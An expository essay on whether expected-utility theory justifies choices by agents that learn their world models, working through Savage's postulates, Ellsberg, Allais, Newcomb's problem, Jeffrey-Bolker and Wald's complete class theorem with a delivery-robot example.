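# Justifying expected-utility choice for agents that learn their world models

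## The decision problem and the claim to be justified

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in philosophy, economics and statistics. It applies to any agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, that must pick an option without knowing how it will turn out. For each option, the agent lists the possible results, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds these products to get the option's expected utility. The agent then picks an option with the highest expected utility.

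Two families of theorems, with roots in the 1940s and 1950s, supply the usual reasons for choosing by expected utility. They were meant for agents that can list in advance every way the world might be. Many artificial agents start with much less than such a list. They build a model of the world from experience, act on it, and rebuild it when it fails, so it is not obvious that the theorems apply to them.

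### States, acts and consequences

Most of the vocabulary comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In Savage (1972), a state is a complete description of what the agent is uncertain about, and the agent's act must not influence which state obtains. A consequence is what the agent ends up with, described in every respect the agent cares about. An act is an option, represented as a function from states to consequences. Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg of unknown quality. The act "break it into the bowl" yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is good, and no omelet and five good eggs wasted if it is rotten.

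Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a river. It can use a bridge, which is quick but sometimes closed, or a longer road that is always passable. The robot's utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each consequence, are as follows.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Take the road | 6 | 6 |

The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Doubling every figure and adding 5 gives 25, 5 and 17, but no choice changes, because the road's result still lies six tenths of the way from the worst result to the best.

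For an act f, with P(s) the probability of state s and u(f(s)) the utility of what f yields there, the formula is

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

If the robot gives "open" probability p, the bridge has expected utility 10p and the road has expected utility 6, so the bridge is better exactly when p exceeds 0.6.

Such a table misleads if its states are badly chosen. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, lists several conditions for a well-formed problem, including that the agent does not believe it can causally influence which state obtains. His counterexample is a man who likes to drink at parties and has to drive home. If he takes "accident" and "no accident" as his states, drinking scores one point higher in both columns and so seems better, although it makes an accident more likely. The robot would make the same mistake if it treated "the bridge collapses" as a state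 when its own weight could bring the bridge down. The state should instead be the load the bridge can bear, which does not depend on the robot's route.

When an agent is unsure what its acts would do, Savage includes that uncertainty in the description of the states. In his example, a cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelet, which makes four states. Savage thought this method worked in full generality, though he conceded that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. A learning agent relies heavily on this method because it starts out not knowing the effects of its own acts.

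### What an observation is worth

Now give the robot a sensor that reads "open" or "closed" and is right 80% of the time in either state. Before the reading, the robot gives both states a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are its prior. Bayes' theorem turns them into posterior probabilities, the ones it should hold after the reading:

P(open | reading) = P(reading | open) × P(open) / P(reading).

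For the reading "open", the numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The denominator adds the probability that the bridge is closed and the sensor is wrong, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The posterior is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The same steps for the reading "closed" give 0.2.

At 0.8, the bridge has an expected utility of 8, so the robot takes it. At 0.2, the bridge has an expected utility of 2, so the robot takes the road, which has 6. Each reading comes up half the time, so the robot's expected utility before it looks is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Without the sensor, its best option was the road, at 6, so the reading adds 1 to its expected utility.

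A plan such as "bridge on 'open', road on 'closed'" is a decision rule, or policy. It specifies what to do after each possible sequence of observations, and it may randomize. The robot has four deterministic rules. Following the sensor scores 7, always taking the road 6, always taking the bridge 5, and going against the sensor 4. Savage treats the choice of a whole rule as one decision, made once. The number of rules grows fast. In his example, a shopper who can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes after one of five possible impressions of their quality has 1,024 rules, and the best one raises expected utility from 1 to about 1.26.

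A free observation can never lower expected utility, because the agent can ignore it. Savage's hard case is a patient whose remaining life would be agony if he knew he was dying. The observation is not free in that case, because the news itself would harm him. An observation can also be worth nothing, if no result would change the agent's choice. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.2, even the reading "open" would have raised that probability only to 0.5, below the 0.6 it needs, and the robot would have taken the road whatever the reading.

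The gain of 1 also depends on the sensor being as accurate as the robot believes. If the sensor is in fact right only half the time, a robot that keeps trusting it will average 5.5, which is worse than never looking. The theorem about free observations concerns expected utility calculated with the agent's own probabilities, which a learning agent has to learn.

### Learning a model of the world

A world model is the agent's learned account of how observations and consequences depend on its actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a formula with adjustable parameters. Given the present condition of the environment and an action, the formula yields probabilities for the next condition, the next observation and the reward. (Engineers call that momentary condition a "state" too. It changes as the agent acts, whereas a state in Savage's sense does not, and so has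 to describe how the environment would respond to every action open to the agent.)

A model-based agent repeatedly plans with its current model, acts, compares the result with its prediction, and adjusts the model's parameters. This approach is appealing because the agent can learn from less real experience. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes an early test of Dyna, a 1990 design by Richard Sutton in which the agent practices with its model between real steps. With fifty simulated updates per real step, the agent came close to the best route through a maze in about three attempts, compared with about twenty-five without simulated updates.

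*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that inaccuracies in a learned model are especially harmful when the model is used for optimization, as it is in this loop. A planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted value, so it tends to find actions whose value the model overestimates. The textbook then describes a planning scheme that uses a posterior distribution over the model's parameters, which applies Bayes' theorem to models as the earlier example applied it to bridges.

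The robot can do this in a small example. Suppose it considers two models, one on which the bridge is open on 80% of days and one on which it is open on 20%, with each day independent of the last. It gives each model a weight of 0.5, so its probability that the bridge is open today is 0.5, and it takes the road. If it learns that the bridge was open yesterday, the weight on the first model rises to 0.8. The probability for today becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which gives the bridge an expected utility of 6.8, so the robot takes the bridge instead. The robot has learned something about how its world works through ordinary updating over a list of models that it had from the start.

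In Levine's (2026) formal description of an agent, in *Math for AI Safety*, the agent updates its belief with each observation while its world model stays fixed. An agent unsure of the dynamics can treat the unknown parameters as part of the hidden state. Levine adds that this description is somewhat unrealistic, because real agents also revise the model itself. Suppose the robot arrives to find a new sign that admits pedestrians and bars machines. Neither of its models can represent this rule. The robot can use Bayes' theorem to shift probability among the states already on its list, but not to add a new one. Learning what the states are therefore needs a different treatment from learning which known state holds, and the theory provides a ready method only for the latter.

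### Three claims about expected utility

The statement that rational agents maximize expected utility can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is often taken for an argument for another. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, separates interpretive, normative and action-guiding uses of the theory. As claims about an agent, they come to this:

- Descriptive: there are some probabilities and utilities for which the agent's choices maximize expected utility.
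- Normative: the agent ought to choose in a way that maximizes expected utility by its own probabilities and utilities.
- Procedural: the agent ought to work out expected utilities and choose by the result.

A robot with no beliefs can satisfy the descriptive claim. If its sensor is wired directly to its steering, so that "open" sends it to the bridge and "closed" sends it to the road, its behaviour is optimal for the utilities in the table and a prior of 0.5, but also for any other prior between about 0.27 and 0.86. The wire contains none of these numbers, and an observer could not tell from the robot's behaviour which prior to attribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* caution that, in Savage's theorem too, the probabilities and utilities derived from an agent's preferences need not be its actual beliefs and desires, though an inference to the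 best explanation may favour reading them that way.

There is recent evidence that the gap matters in practice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility ranking to the answers. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fit. The experimenters then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text a model wrote for a high-ranked outcome to the text it wrote for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since simply urging them to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to the sponsor, since their work got worse when the offer was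 to fund something harmful. The study covers only writing and translation, but in those tasks a utility function that predicted the models' choices between outcomes very well did not detectably predict the quality of their work.

Savage called his postulates a crude and shallow theory of how people behave, and wanted them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". The theorems have to support this normative reading, rather than the descriptive one, if they are to justify expected-utility choice.

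The procedural claim needs a further argument. Thoma points out that expected utility could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad method for making them, if agents are poor at the calculation and do better with simple rules of thumb. Joyce also treats it as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life in advance by his own principle, and beyond human power to plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People confine themselves to what he called small worlds, which are simplified problems like the robot's table, which leaves out the battery, the weather and the traffic. He could give no general criteria for choosing these small worlds. Anyone who builds a learning agent has to make the same choice when deciding what its model may contain.

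### Two routes and their premises

One route to the normative claim starts from preferences. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, then there are a probability function and a utility function for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The other route starts from dominance. A rule is dominated if some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under suitable conditions, every undominated rule either maximizes expected utility for some prior or is a limit of rules that do.

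Neither route selects the prior. A robot that begins at 0.1 and one that begins at 0.9 can both pass, though with the same sensor the one will always take the road and the other always the bridge. Both routes also rest on premises that are easy to grant for the robot's table and much harder to grant for an agent that learns:

- The set of states is fixed. The agent can list at the outset every possibility that bears on its choice, and nothing it meets later adds to the list.
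- The model class, meaning the set of world models that the agent can represent, contains one that matches the world. The theorems compare acts and rules only across the states on the list, so if the true state is missing, they carry no assurance about how the agent will actually fare.
- The agent's preferences are coherent, and stay so as it learns and as one choice follows another. The preference route assumes this openly. The dominance route takes the utilities as given, and so inherits the question of where they came from.
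- The agent has enough computation to update its probabilities and compare its rules. Four rules are no burden, but with two options and twenty yes-or-no sensors there is one rule for every way of assigning an option to each of 1,048,576 combined readings, or 2 to the power 1,048,576.

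## Apply Savage's theorem to the agent's preferences

Savage's theorem starts with only an agent's preference ranking of acts, from better to worse. Its axioms are seven postulates about that ranking.

### The seven postulates

An event is any set of states. The notation f ≽ g means that the agent finds act f at least as good as act g, f ≻ g that it finds f strictly better, and f ∼ g that it finds them equally good. A consequence x also stands for the constant act that yields x in every state. The act "f on E, h off E" agrees with f in the states of event E and with h in all others. An event is null if the consequences that acts yield in its states never affect the agent's preferences. The null events will turn out to be those with probability zero.

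Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023), in *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility*, list the postulates in a form equivalent to this one:

- P1, ordering. For all acts, f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking never runs in a circle.
- P2, the sure-thing principle. (f on E, h off E) ≽ (g on E, h off E) exactly when (f on E, k off E) ≽ (g on E, k off E). If two acts have the same results outside E, it makes no difference what those shared results are.
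- P3, state independence. If E is not null, (x on E, h off E) ≽ (y on E, h off E) exactly when x ≽ y. Learning which event holds never reverses the ranking of two consequences.
- P4, comparative probability. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then (x on A, y off A) ≽ (x on B, y off B) exactly when (x′ on A, y′ off A) ≽ (x′ on B, y′ off B). Which event the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
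- P5, nontriviality. For some consequences, x ≻ y.
- P6, small events. If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x the states divide into finitely many events so small that changing f, or g, to x on any one of them leaves f ≻ g.
- P7, dominance. If f is better, given E, than every single consequence that g yields in E, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds if every consequence that f yields in E is better, given E, than g.

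Preferences satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates exactly when there are a probability P and a utility function u such that f ≽ g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g). P is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of unit and zero point.

The theorem also says that u is bounded above and below. A robot that valued every further parcel as much as the last, without limit, would violate at least one postulate. P need only be finitely additive, which means that the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events must add up, but those of infinitely many need not. Harju and colleagues use such a probability on the positive integers. It assigns 1/2 to the set of odd numbers, 1/3 to the set containing every third number, and 0 to each single number, although the whole set of positive integers has probability 1.

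One of Savage's seven postulates is redundant. Hartmann proved in 2020 that P3 follows from the other six. Harju and colleagues then showed that none of those six follows from the other five, by constructing for each one a preference that violates it and satisfies the other five. If there are only finitely many consequences, as for the robot, P7 can be dropped but P3 is needed.

### From bets to probabilities and utilities

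The delivery robot ranks three consequences: fast delivery, slow delivery and no delivery. Suppose it has learned that the bridge was open yesterday, so it gives "open today" a probability of 0.68, as in the two-model example. An observer who doesn't know the robot's probabilities or utilities can recover them from its preferences in three steps.

The observer first offers the robot bets that each yield fast delivery if a given event occurs and no delivery otherwise. If the robot would rather bet on "open" than on "closed", the observer counts "open" as more probable. P4 ensures that the robot's choice stays the same if the prizes are swapped for another pair, such as slow delivery and none. P2 ensures that if "open" is more probable than "closed and windy", the ranking stays the same when the observer adds a third event, incompatible with both, to each side.

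Comparisons alone do not determine numerical probabilities. "Open is more probable than closed" fits every probability of open above 0.5. A set of comparisons can also fit no probabilities at all. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) cites a ranking of the events over five states that meets the usual conditions for comparative probability but matches no probability function.

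P6 closes the gap by guaranteeing partitions fine enough to measure the probability of any event. If a robot is indifferent between betting on any two sectors of a ten-sector wheel, each sector must have probability 1/10. Suppose the robot would rather bet on "open" than on six sectors, but would rather bet on seven sectors than on "open". Its probability for "open" then lies between 0.6 and 0.7, which is enough to settle the choice between bridge and road. With a hundred such sectors, the robot is indifferent between "open" and 68 of them, so the probability is 0.68. Savage's proof uses the states themselves to construct the equivalent of a wheel. As Gaifman and Liu describe it, he splits an event into two roughly equally probable parts and a leftover, then moves pieces of the leftover into the parts, so that each new leftover is no more probable than what he moved out. He repeats this to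 get partitions into as many nearly equally probable events as he needs.

The observer then assigns fast delivery a utility of 10 and no delivery a utility of 0. The robot is indifferent between a guaranteed slow delivery and a bet that yields fast delivery on 60 of the 100 sectors, so slow delivery has a utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Since "open" has probability 0.68, the expected utility is again 6.8 for the bridge and 6 for the road.

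In everyday life people reason the other way, from probabilities and utilities to preferences. Gaifman and Liu point out that Savage's cook would decide about the sixth egg by asking how likely it is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer, and would rank his acts afterwards. The theorem works as a justification only if the postulates are themselves rational requirements on preferences. Then anyone who accepts them is committed to expected utility. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) finds only two clear candidates, transitivity and the sure-thing principle. P5 and P6 are there to make the proof work, and he agrees with Joyce that rationality doesn't require completeness either, the half of P1 that requires the agent to compare every pair of acts.

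### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which sensible people seem to reject the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Four bets on the color of one randomly drawn ball pay as follows.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
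| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. But within each pair, both bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, and the two pairs differ only in that amount. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers red to black to also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

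No probabilities fit these choices. Red has probability 1/3, so a person who prefers red to black must give black a lower probability, say 0.30. Yellow then has probability 0.37, to two places, which makes "red or yellow" more likely (0.70) than "black or yellow" (0.67). The person should therefore have chosen "red or yellow", but chose "black or yellow".

Bradley reports that most of Savage's supporters reply that the choices are irrational. The principle has a strong argument behind it, since a result that the agent gets either way seems to be no reason to prefer one option. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, defends the choices as reasonable, at least when the stakes are high. He draws on Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who argue that when an agent has neither frequencies nor a real symmetry to go on, any particular prior is arbitrary, and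 admitting this may be more rational than picking one for the sake of coherence. One rule that permits Ellsberg's choices rates each bet by its worst case over a set of priors. If the number of black balls can be anywhere from 0 to 60, the worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the first choice, and 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow in the second.

A learning agent often faces Ellsberg's problem. Suppose a robot's records show that an old bridge was open on 500 of 1,000 days, and it has no records for a new one. If it gives both a probability of 0.5 of being open, P1 to P7 require it to be indifferent between them, which seems to ignore the difference in evidence. A good reply in Savage's defense is that the difference affects how much each probability changes when the robot learns something. Seeing the new bridge open on one day can raise its probability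 from 0.5 to 0.68, as in the two-model example, while one more open day would barely change the old bridge's probability. So a Savage agent has a reason to try the new bridge first if it will use the bridges many times. This reply doesn't help with a single high-stakes choice, where the agent can't use what it learns afterward. It also doesn't explain where the 0.5 for the new bridge came from.

Maurice Allais had found another apparent violation, in which all the probabilities are known. In Bradley's version, a hat holds 100 numbered tickets. One option pays $1 million whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 10 and $1 million on the remaining 90. Many people take the certain million. When the prize on those 90 tickets drops from $1 million to nothing for both options, many switch to the chance of $5 million. P2 forbids the switch, because the two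 options pay the same as each other on those 90 tickets in both choices.

A defender of P2 can reply that the table omits regret. Ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a certain million than when that outcome was likely all along. Once the consequences include regret, the options no longer share the consequences P2 assumes they share, and the conflict disappears. Bradley thinks this partly saves P2 as a norm. It also makes P2 harder to test, since a critic can no longer read the consequences off the table. The finer description also creates problems elsewhere in Savage's theory.

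### What the agent must be able to rank

Savage counts every function from states to consequences as an act, and his postulates apply to all of them. With two states and three consequences, the robot has 3 × 3 = 9 acts to rank, although it can perform only two. One of the other seven yields a fast delivery if the bridge is closed and no delivery if it is open. Savage compared such acts to construction lines in geometry, which help with the proof and need not be part of the figure. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that compares Savage's framework with a rival one, objects that an agent would have to rank acts it knows to be impossible, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not.

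The constant acts cause the most trouble. Gaifman and Liu return to the omelet, where Savage's assumptions require an act that yields a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. The cook can imagine such an act, but he also has to rank it alongside real options. The robot already faced the same problem with the bets on the wheel, since a bet on 60 sectors yields fast delivery even on days when the bridge is closed. Such a bet makes sense if "fast delivery" means only that the parcel arrives within ten minutes, because a drone might have carried it, but not if the consequence is "crossed the bridge and arrived within ten minutes".

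P3 and P4 require consequences to be described so fully that their value no longer depends on the state, but a consequence described that fully usually cannot occur in every state, so careful description does not help. Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a letter to Savage in 1971. Bradley gives the example of life insurance, where a payout is worth something different to the buyer alive and dead. The consequence therefore has to be "payout and dead", which no act can deliver in a state where the buyer is alive. Savage replied that a consequence is ultimately an experience of the person. Bradley is not persuaded, because the value of an experience also varies with the state. He would usually rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend has just died. Including regret in the consequences, which reconciled P2 with Allais's example, causes the same problem, because "nothing,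 after turning down a certain million" would have to be a possible result of acts that never involved a certain million.

Gaifman and Liu show that much of this burden is unnecessary. If the theory covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, it needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, to assign a utility to every consequence that some act can produce. A designer could meet that condition for the robot with any two consequences that are possible in any weather and not equally good, such as a full and an empty battery.

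The assumption that utility does not depend on the state is harder to drop, because without it the probability is not unique. Suppose the robot gives "open" a probability of 0.68 and has utilities of 10, 6 and 0. A second robot gives "open" and "closed" 0.5 each, but cares more about deliveries on days when the bridge is open. It multiplies every utility by 1.36 on those days and by 0.64 on the others. For the second robot, the bridge is worth 0.5 × 13.6 = 6.8, and the road is worth 0.5 × 8.16 + 0.5 × 3.84 = 6. These are the same values as for the first robot. Every other act also has the same expected utility for both, so they always make the same choices. Savage's theorem picks out 0.68 only because it excludes utilities that vary with the state. P3 does not rule out the second robot, since both robots rank the three consequences in the same order on both kinds of day.

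The two robots show that the derived probabilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs, and Bradley reaches the same conclusion. This weakens the normative claim, which was about the agent's own probabilities. It matters especially for an agent that learns, because its designers want its beliefs to follow the evidence, and its choices on a single day do not show whether they do.

P6 requires infinitely many states. Suppose the robot would rather bet on "open" than on "closed". By P6, the states must divide into events so small that adding any one of them to "closed" leaves "open" the better bet. With only two states, one of these events has to contain "open", and adding it to "closed" produces a certainty. Any finite list of states fails too, because events cannot be divided into anything smaller than single states. The usual remedy is to let each state also describe a spinning wheel or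 an endless series of coin tosses. This is harmless for the robot, but the theorem then applies to a larger problem than the one the robot faces. In *Savage for dummies and experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) replace P6 with two weaker conditions. One forbids an infinite sequence of equally probable, non-null events that exclude one another. The other requires that if improving an act on a whole event would make it better than a rival act, then improving it on some part of that event would make it exactly as good as the rival. Some finite problems satisfy both conditions, including a bet on a wheel with n equal sectors. The requirement of infinitely many states is probably the easiest of the structural demands to relax.

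### When states depend on acts

Savage's formula uses the same P(s) for every act, which is why "accident" was not a proper state for the man at the party. P2 also depends on states being independent of acts. Bradley points out that two acts with the same possible consequences can differ in value if one makes the good consequence more probable. Savage rules this out by treating an act as just a list of consequences, one for each state.

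*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) handles cases where a learning agent's action may affect the event by having the agent treat its choice as one between two environments, one resulting from each action. This resembles Savage's method of including the effects of acts in the states. It works as long as the environment responds to the agent's actions, but runs into difficulty when the environment responds to a prediction of them.

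*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced philosophers to the standard example. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours and filled two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out the case of a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Yet whether the million is there or not, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The two arguments conflict even when the predictor is far less accurate, because the expected-value calculation favors taking one box whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

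Savage's seven postulates don't determine which states to use in Newcomb's problem, and his theorem gives different answers for different states. With the states "million there" and "million not there", P(s) is the same for both acts, so taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff, by $1,000, for any prior. With the states "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", at probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, taking one box has the higher expected payoff, by $979,000. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* traces the disagreement to what "independent" means. If states must be causally independent of acts, the first pair is correct and the result is causal decision theory. If they must be probabilistically independent, so that the act is no evidence about the state, the second pair is correct and the result is evidential decision theory.

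A program whose code others can read or run is easy to predict, and it may face the same predictor many times while it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners in environments that can respond to the learner's policy. These learners estimate the value of each action from experience and favour the action with the highest estimate. The paper proves that any policy these learners settle on is ratifiable, meaning that it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy.

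For example, suppose that each morning the bridge's operator runs a copy of the robot's program, with fresh random numbers, and closes the bridge if the copy chooses it. If the robot's policy is to take the bridge with probability q, the bridge is open with probability 1 − q. Taking the bridge is then worth 10(1 − q) on average, and the road is worth 6. The only ratifiable policy is q = 0.4, where both are worth 6, so the robot averages 6. But the average for the policy as a whole is 10q(1 − q) + 6(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.2, where it is 6.4. A robot that learns action values cannot stay at 0.2, because the bridge seems to be worth 8 there and the road 6. The robot therefore takes the bridge more often, and the operator closes it more often. The robot may not settle at 0.4 either. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases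 a learner normally cannot converge to it, and so does not converge at all.

Savage's theorem can still apply to this robot if we redefine the act as the choice of q, fixed before the operator copies the program, and the state as the operator's rule for opening and closing the bridge. The choice of q doesn't affect the rule, so the independence condition holds, and expected utility recommends q = 0.2. The robot now has to learn how the world responds to whole policies, which takes more experience than learning the reward for each action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Bell and colleagues' results and builds an agent that evaluates policies more directly, by their worst case over a set of models. The repair is limited, however, because the two meanings of independence no longer coincide if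 the operator copied the program last week and the robot is only now deciding whether to depart from it.

### Acts and states in one space

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in the 1960s that does not require independence. It has no separate sets of states, acts and consequences. The agent ranks propositions, including "the bridge is open", "the parcel arrives" and "I take the bridge", by how much it would welcome learning that each is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Its value, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is

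V(A) = Σ P(s | A) × U(A and s), summed over all states s.

The probabilities are now conditional on the act. Suppose the bridge holds with probability 0.55 if the robot drives onto it, because of the robot's weight, and with probability 0.9 if the robot stays away. Then driving onto the bridge has an expected utility of 5.5, so the robot takes the road. If we had used 0.9 for both acts, the expected utility would have been 9 and the robot would have driven onto the bridge.

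The main axiom of the theory is averaging. If A and B exclude each other and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. Another axiom, impartiality, relies on a test for whether two equally good propositions that exclude each other are also equally probable. They are if adding the same third proposition, one that is better or worse than they are, to each leaves the two combinations equally good. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition is added.

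This theory drops some of Savage's strongest requirements. The agent need not rank an omelet made from a rotten egg, since it can leave out any proposition it considers impossible. The value of a consequence may vary with the state. The agent can also assign probabilities to its own future acts, which Savage's framework does not allow. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the theory for an agent that is part of the world it models, arguing that it covers everything the agent can think about and nothing the agent rules out. The theory still requires an infinitely divisible set of propositions, just as Savage's requires events of arbitrarily small probability.

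Under Jeffrey's formula, taking one box has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, since P(million there | I take one box) is 0.99. Causal decision theorists keep the space of propositions but replace the conditional probability with a probability that measures what the act would bring about. The framework accommodates both views and doesn't settle the dispute between them.

Preferences that satisfy all of Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms generally do not determine a unique probability function, whereas preferences that satisfy Savage's do, if utility is state-independent. Suppose one agent gives good news and bad news a probability of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Another gives good news 0.6 and bad news 0.4, with desirabilities of 0.83 and −1.25. Probability times desirability is the same for both agents, 0.5 for the good news and −0.5 for the bad. The second agent's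 numbers come from multiplying each of the first agent's probabilities by 1 + 0.2V, where V is the first agent's desirability for that proposition, and dividing V by the same factor. If the agents' numbers for all other propositions are related in this way, the two agents rank every proposition identically, so we cannot tell from their preferences which of them thinks good news more likely than not.

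Uniqueness returns if desirability has no upper or lower bound, or if the agent's judgements of which propositions are more probable count as data alongside its preferences. Someone who can inspect a learning agent's predictions as well as its choices may therefore lose little by adopting this theory, while someone who can see only the choices loses more.

### What a tester would have to observe

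Neither theory applies to a real agent until someone has established what the agent's preferences are. Savage's postulates concern every pair of acts, and no finite set of choices covers every pair. P6 places no restriction on preferences over a finite set of options. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends instead a test that Echenique and Saito published in 2015, and proposes applying it to language models. The tester names a finite set of states and sells claims that each pay one unit of money in a given state. The agent spends a budget on these claims several times, at different prices. Echenique and Saito found a condition on prices and purchases that holds exactly when some probability, positive for every state, and some utility function with diminishing returns to money would explain all the purchases. A computer can check this condition efficiently.

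In the simplest case, the condition is close to common sense. Suppose the robot can buy claims that pay if the bridge is open and claims that pay if it is closed. In round one, open claims cost 2 and closed claims cost 1. In round two, both cost 1. If the robot buys more open claims and fewer closed claims in round one, when open claims are relatively more expensive, than in round two, no fixed probability and utility of that kind can explain its choices. Passing the test shows only that some probability and utility fit the purchases, and Andrews stresses that both could be terrible.

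The test's result depends on the states it takes as given, and nobody can observe them. In *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, Grabiszewski (2016) makes Ellsberg's choices consistent with expected utility by adding a fourth state in which the bets with known odds win and the others lose, perhaps because the person has misunderstood the experiment. If this state has probability 0.03 and the three colours share the rest equally, the bet on red wins with probability 0.353 and the bet on black with 0.323, while black or yellow wins with 0.677 and red or yellow with 0.647. The usual choices then maximise expected utility, and they would still do so if the fourth state were far less probable. A tester can rule out this explanation by offering further bets whose payoffs differ only in the fourth state. If the agent is indifferent among them, the state is null and cannot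 explain the choices. But the tester has to do this for every extra state that might explain them.

The consequences are no easier to observe. Bradley observes that choices show which option an agent took, but not what it expected the option to yield in each state. If the robot takes the road, it may doubt that the bridge is open or believe that the bridge damages parcels. Bradley says that the natural way to find out is to describe the options to the subject in words, and that a tester who relies on words might as well ask what the subject prefers. With an artificial agent, the tester may instead be able to inspect the consequences its world model predicts for each action. Those predictions are better evidence than the choices alone if the agent uses them when it chooses.

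The tester also needs reason to think that the agent values money, or whatever the bets pay in, equally in every state. Otherwise the inferred probabilities could be wrong, as the two robots illustrated. The agent must not believe that its choice of bet affects the event, or that the tester has predicted it. All the choices must also come from the same stage of learning. A robot that takes the road on Monday, at a probability of 0.5, and the bridge on Tuesday, at 0.68, has reversed its preference without making a mistake on either day. Bets that pay out during the test also teach the agent something. If the agent is software, the tester can avoid this by saving it at one moment and offering each bet to a fresh copy.

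## Apply the complete class theorem to the agent's rules

The dominance argument does not require a ranking of acts the agent could never perform. It starts from a list of states, the rules the agent can actually follow, and a utility for each consequence. It discards only the dominated rules, and the ones that remain are admissible. The statistician Abraham Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, whatever rule an agent follows, some Bayes-optimal rule does at least as well in every state. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied problems with finitely many possibilities and decisions, where the result is easiest to prove.

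### The robot's rules as points

Suppose the delivery robot follows its sensor, which is right 80% of the time. If the bridge is open, the robot crosses 80% of the time and takes the road otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If the bridge is closed, the robot averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. We can plot this rule as the point (9.2, 4.8) on a graph with one axis for each state.

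| Rule | Utility if open | Utility if closed | Optimal when P(open) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 10 | 0 | 6/7 or more |
| Follow the sensor | 9.2 | 4.8 | from 3/11 to 6/7 |
| Always take the road | 6 | 6 | 3/11 or less |
| Toss a coin | 8 | 3 | never |
| Go against the sensor | 6.8 | 1.2 | never |

Following the sensor beats the coin toss by 1.2 if the bridge is open and by 1.8 if it is closed, so the coin toss is dominated. Tossing the coin is therefore a mistake however likely the bridge is to be open. None of the top three rules dominates another, because switching between them always gains something in one state and loses something in the other.

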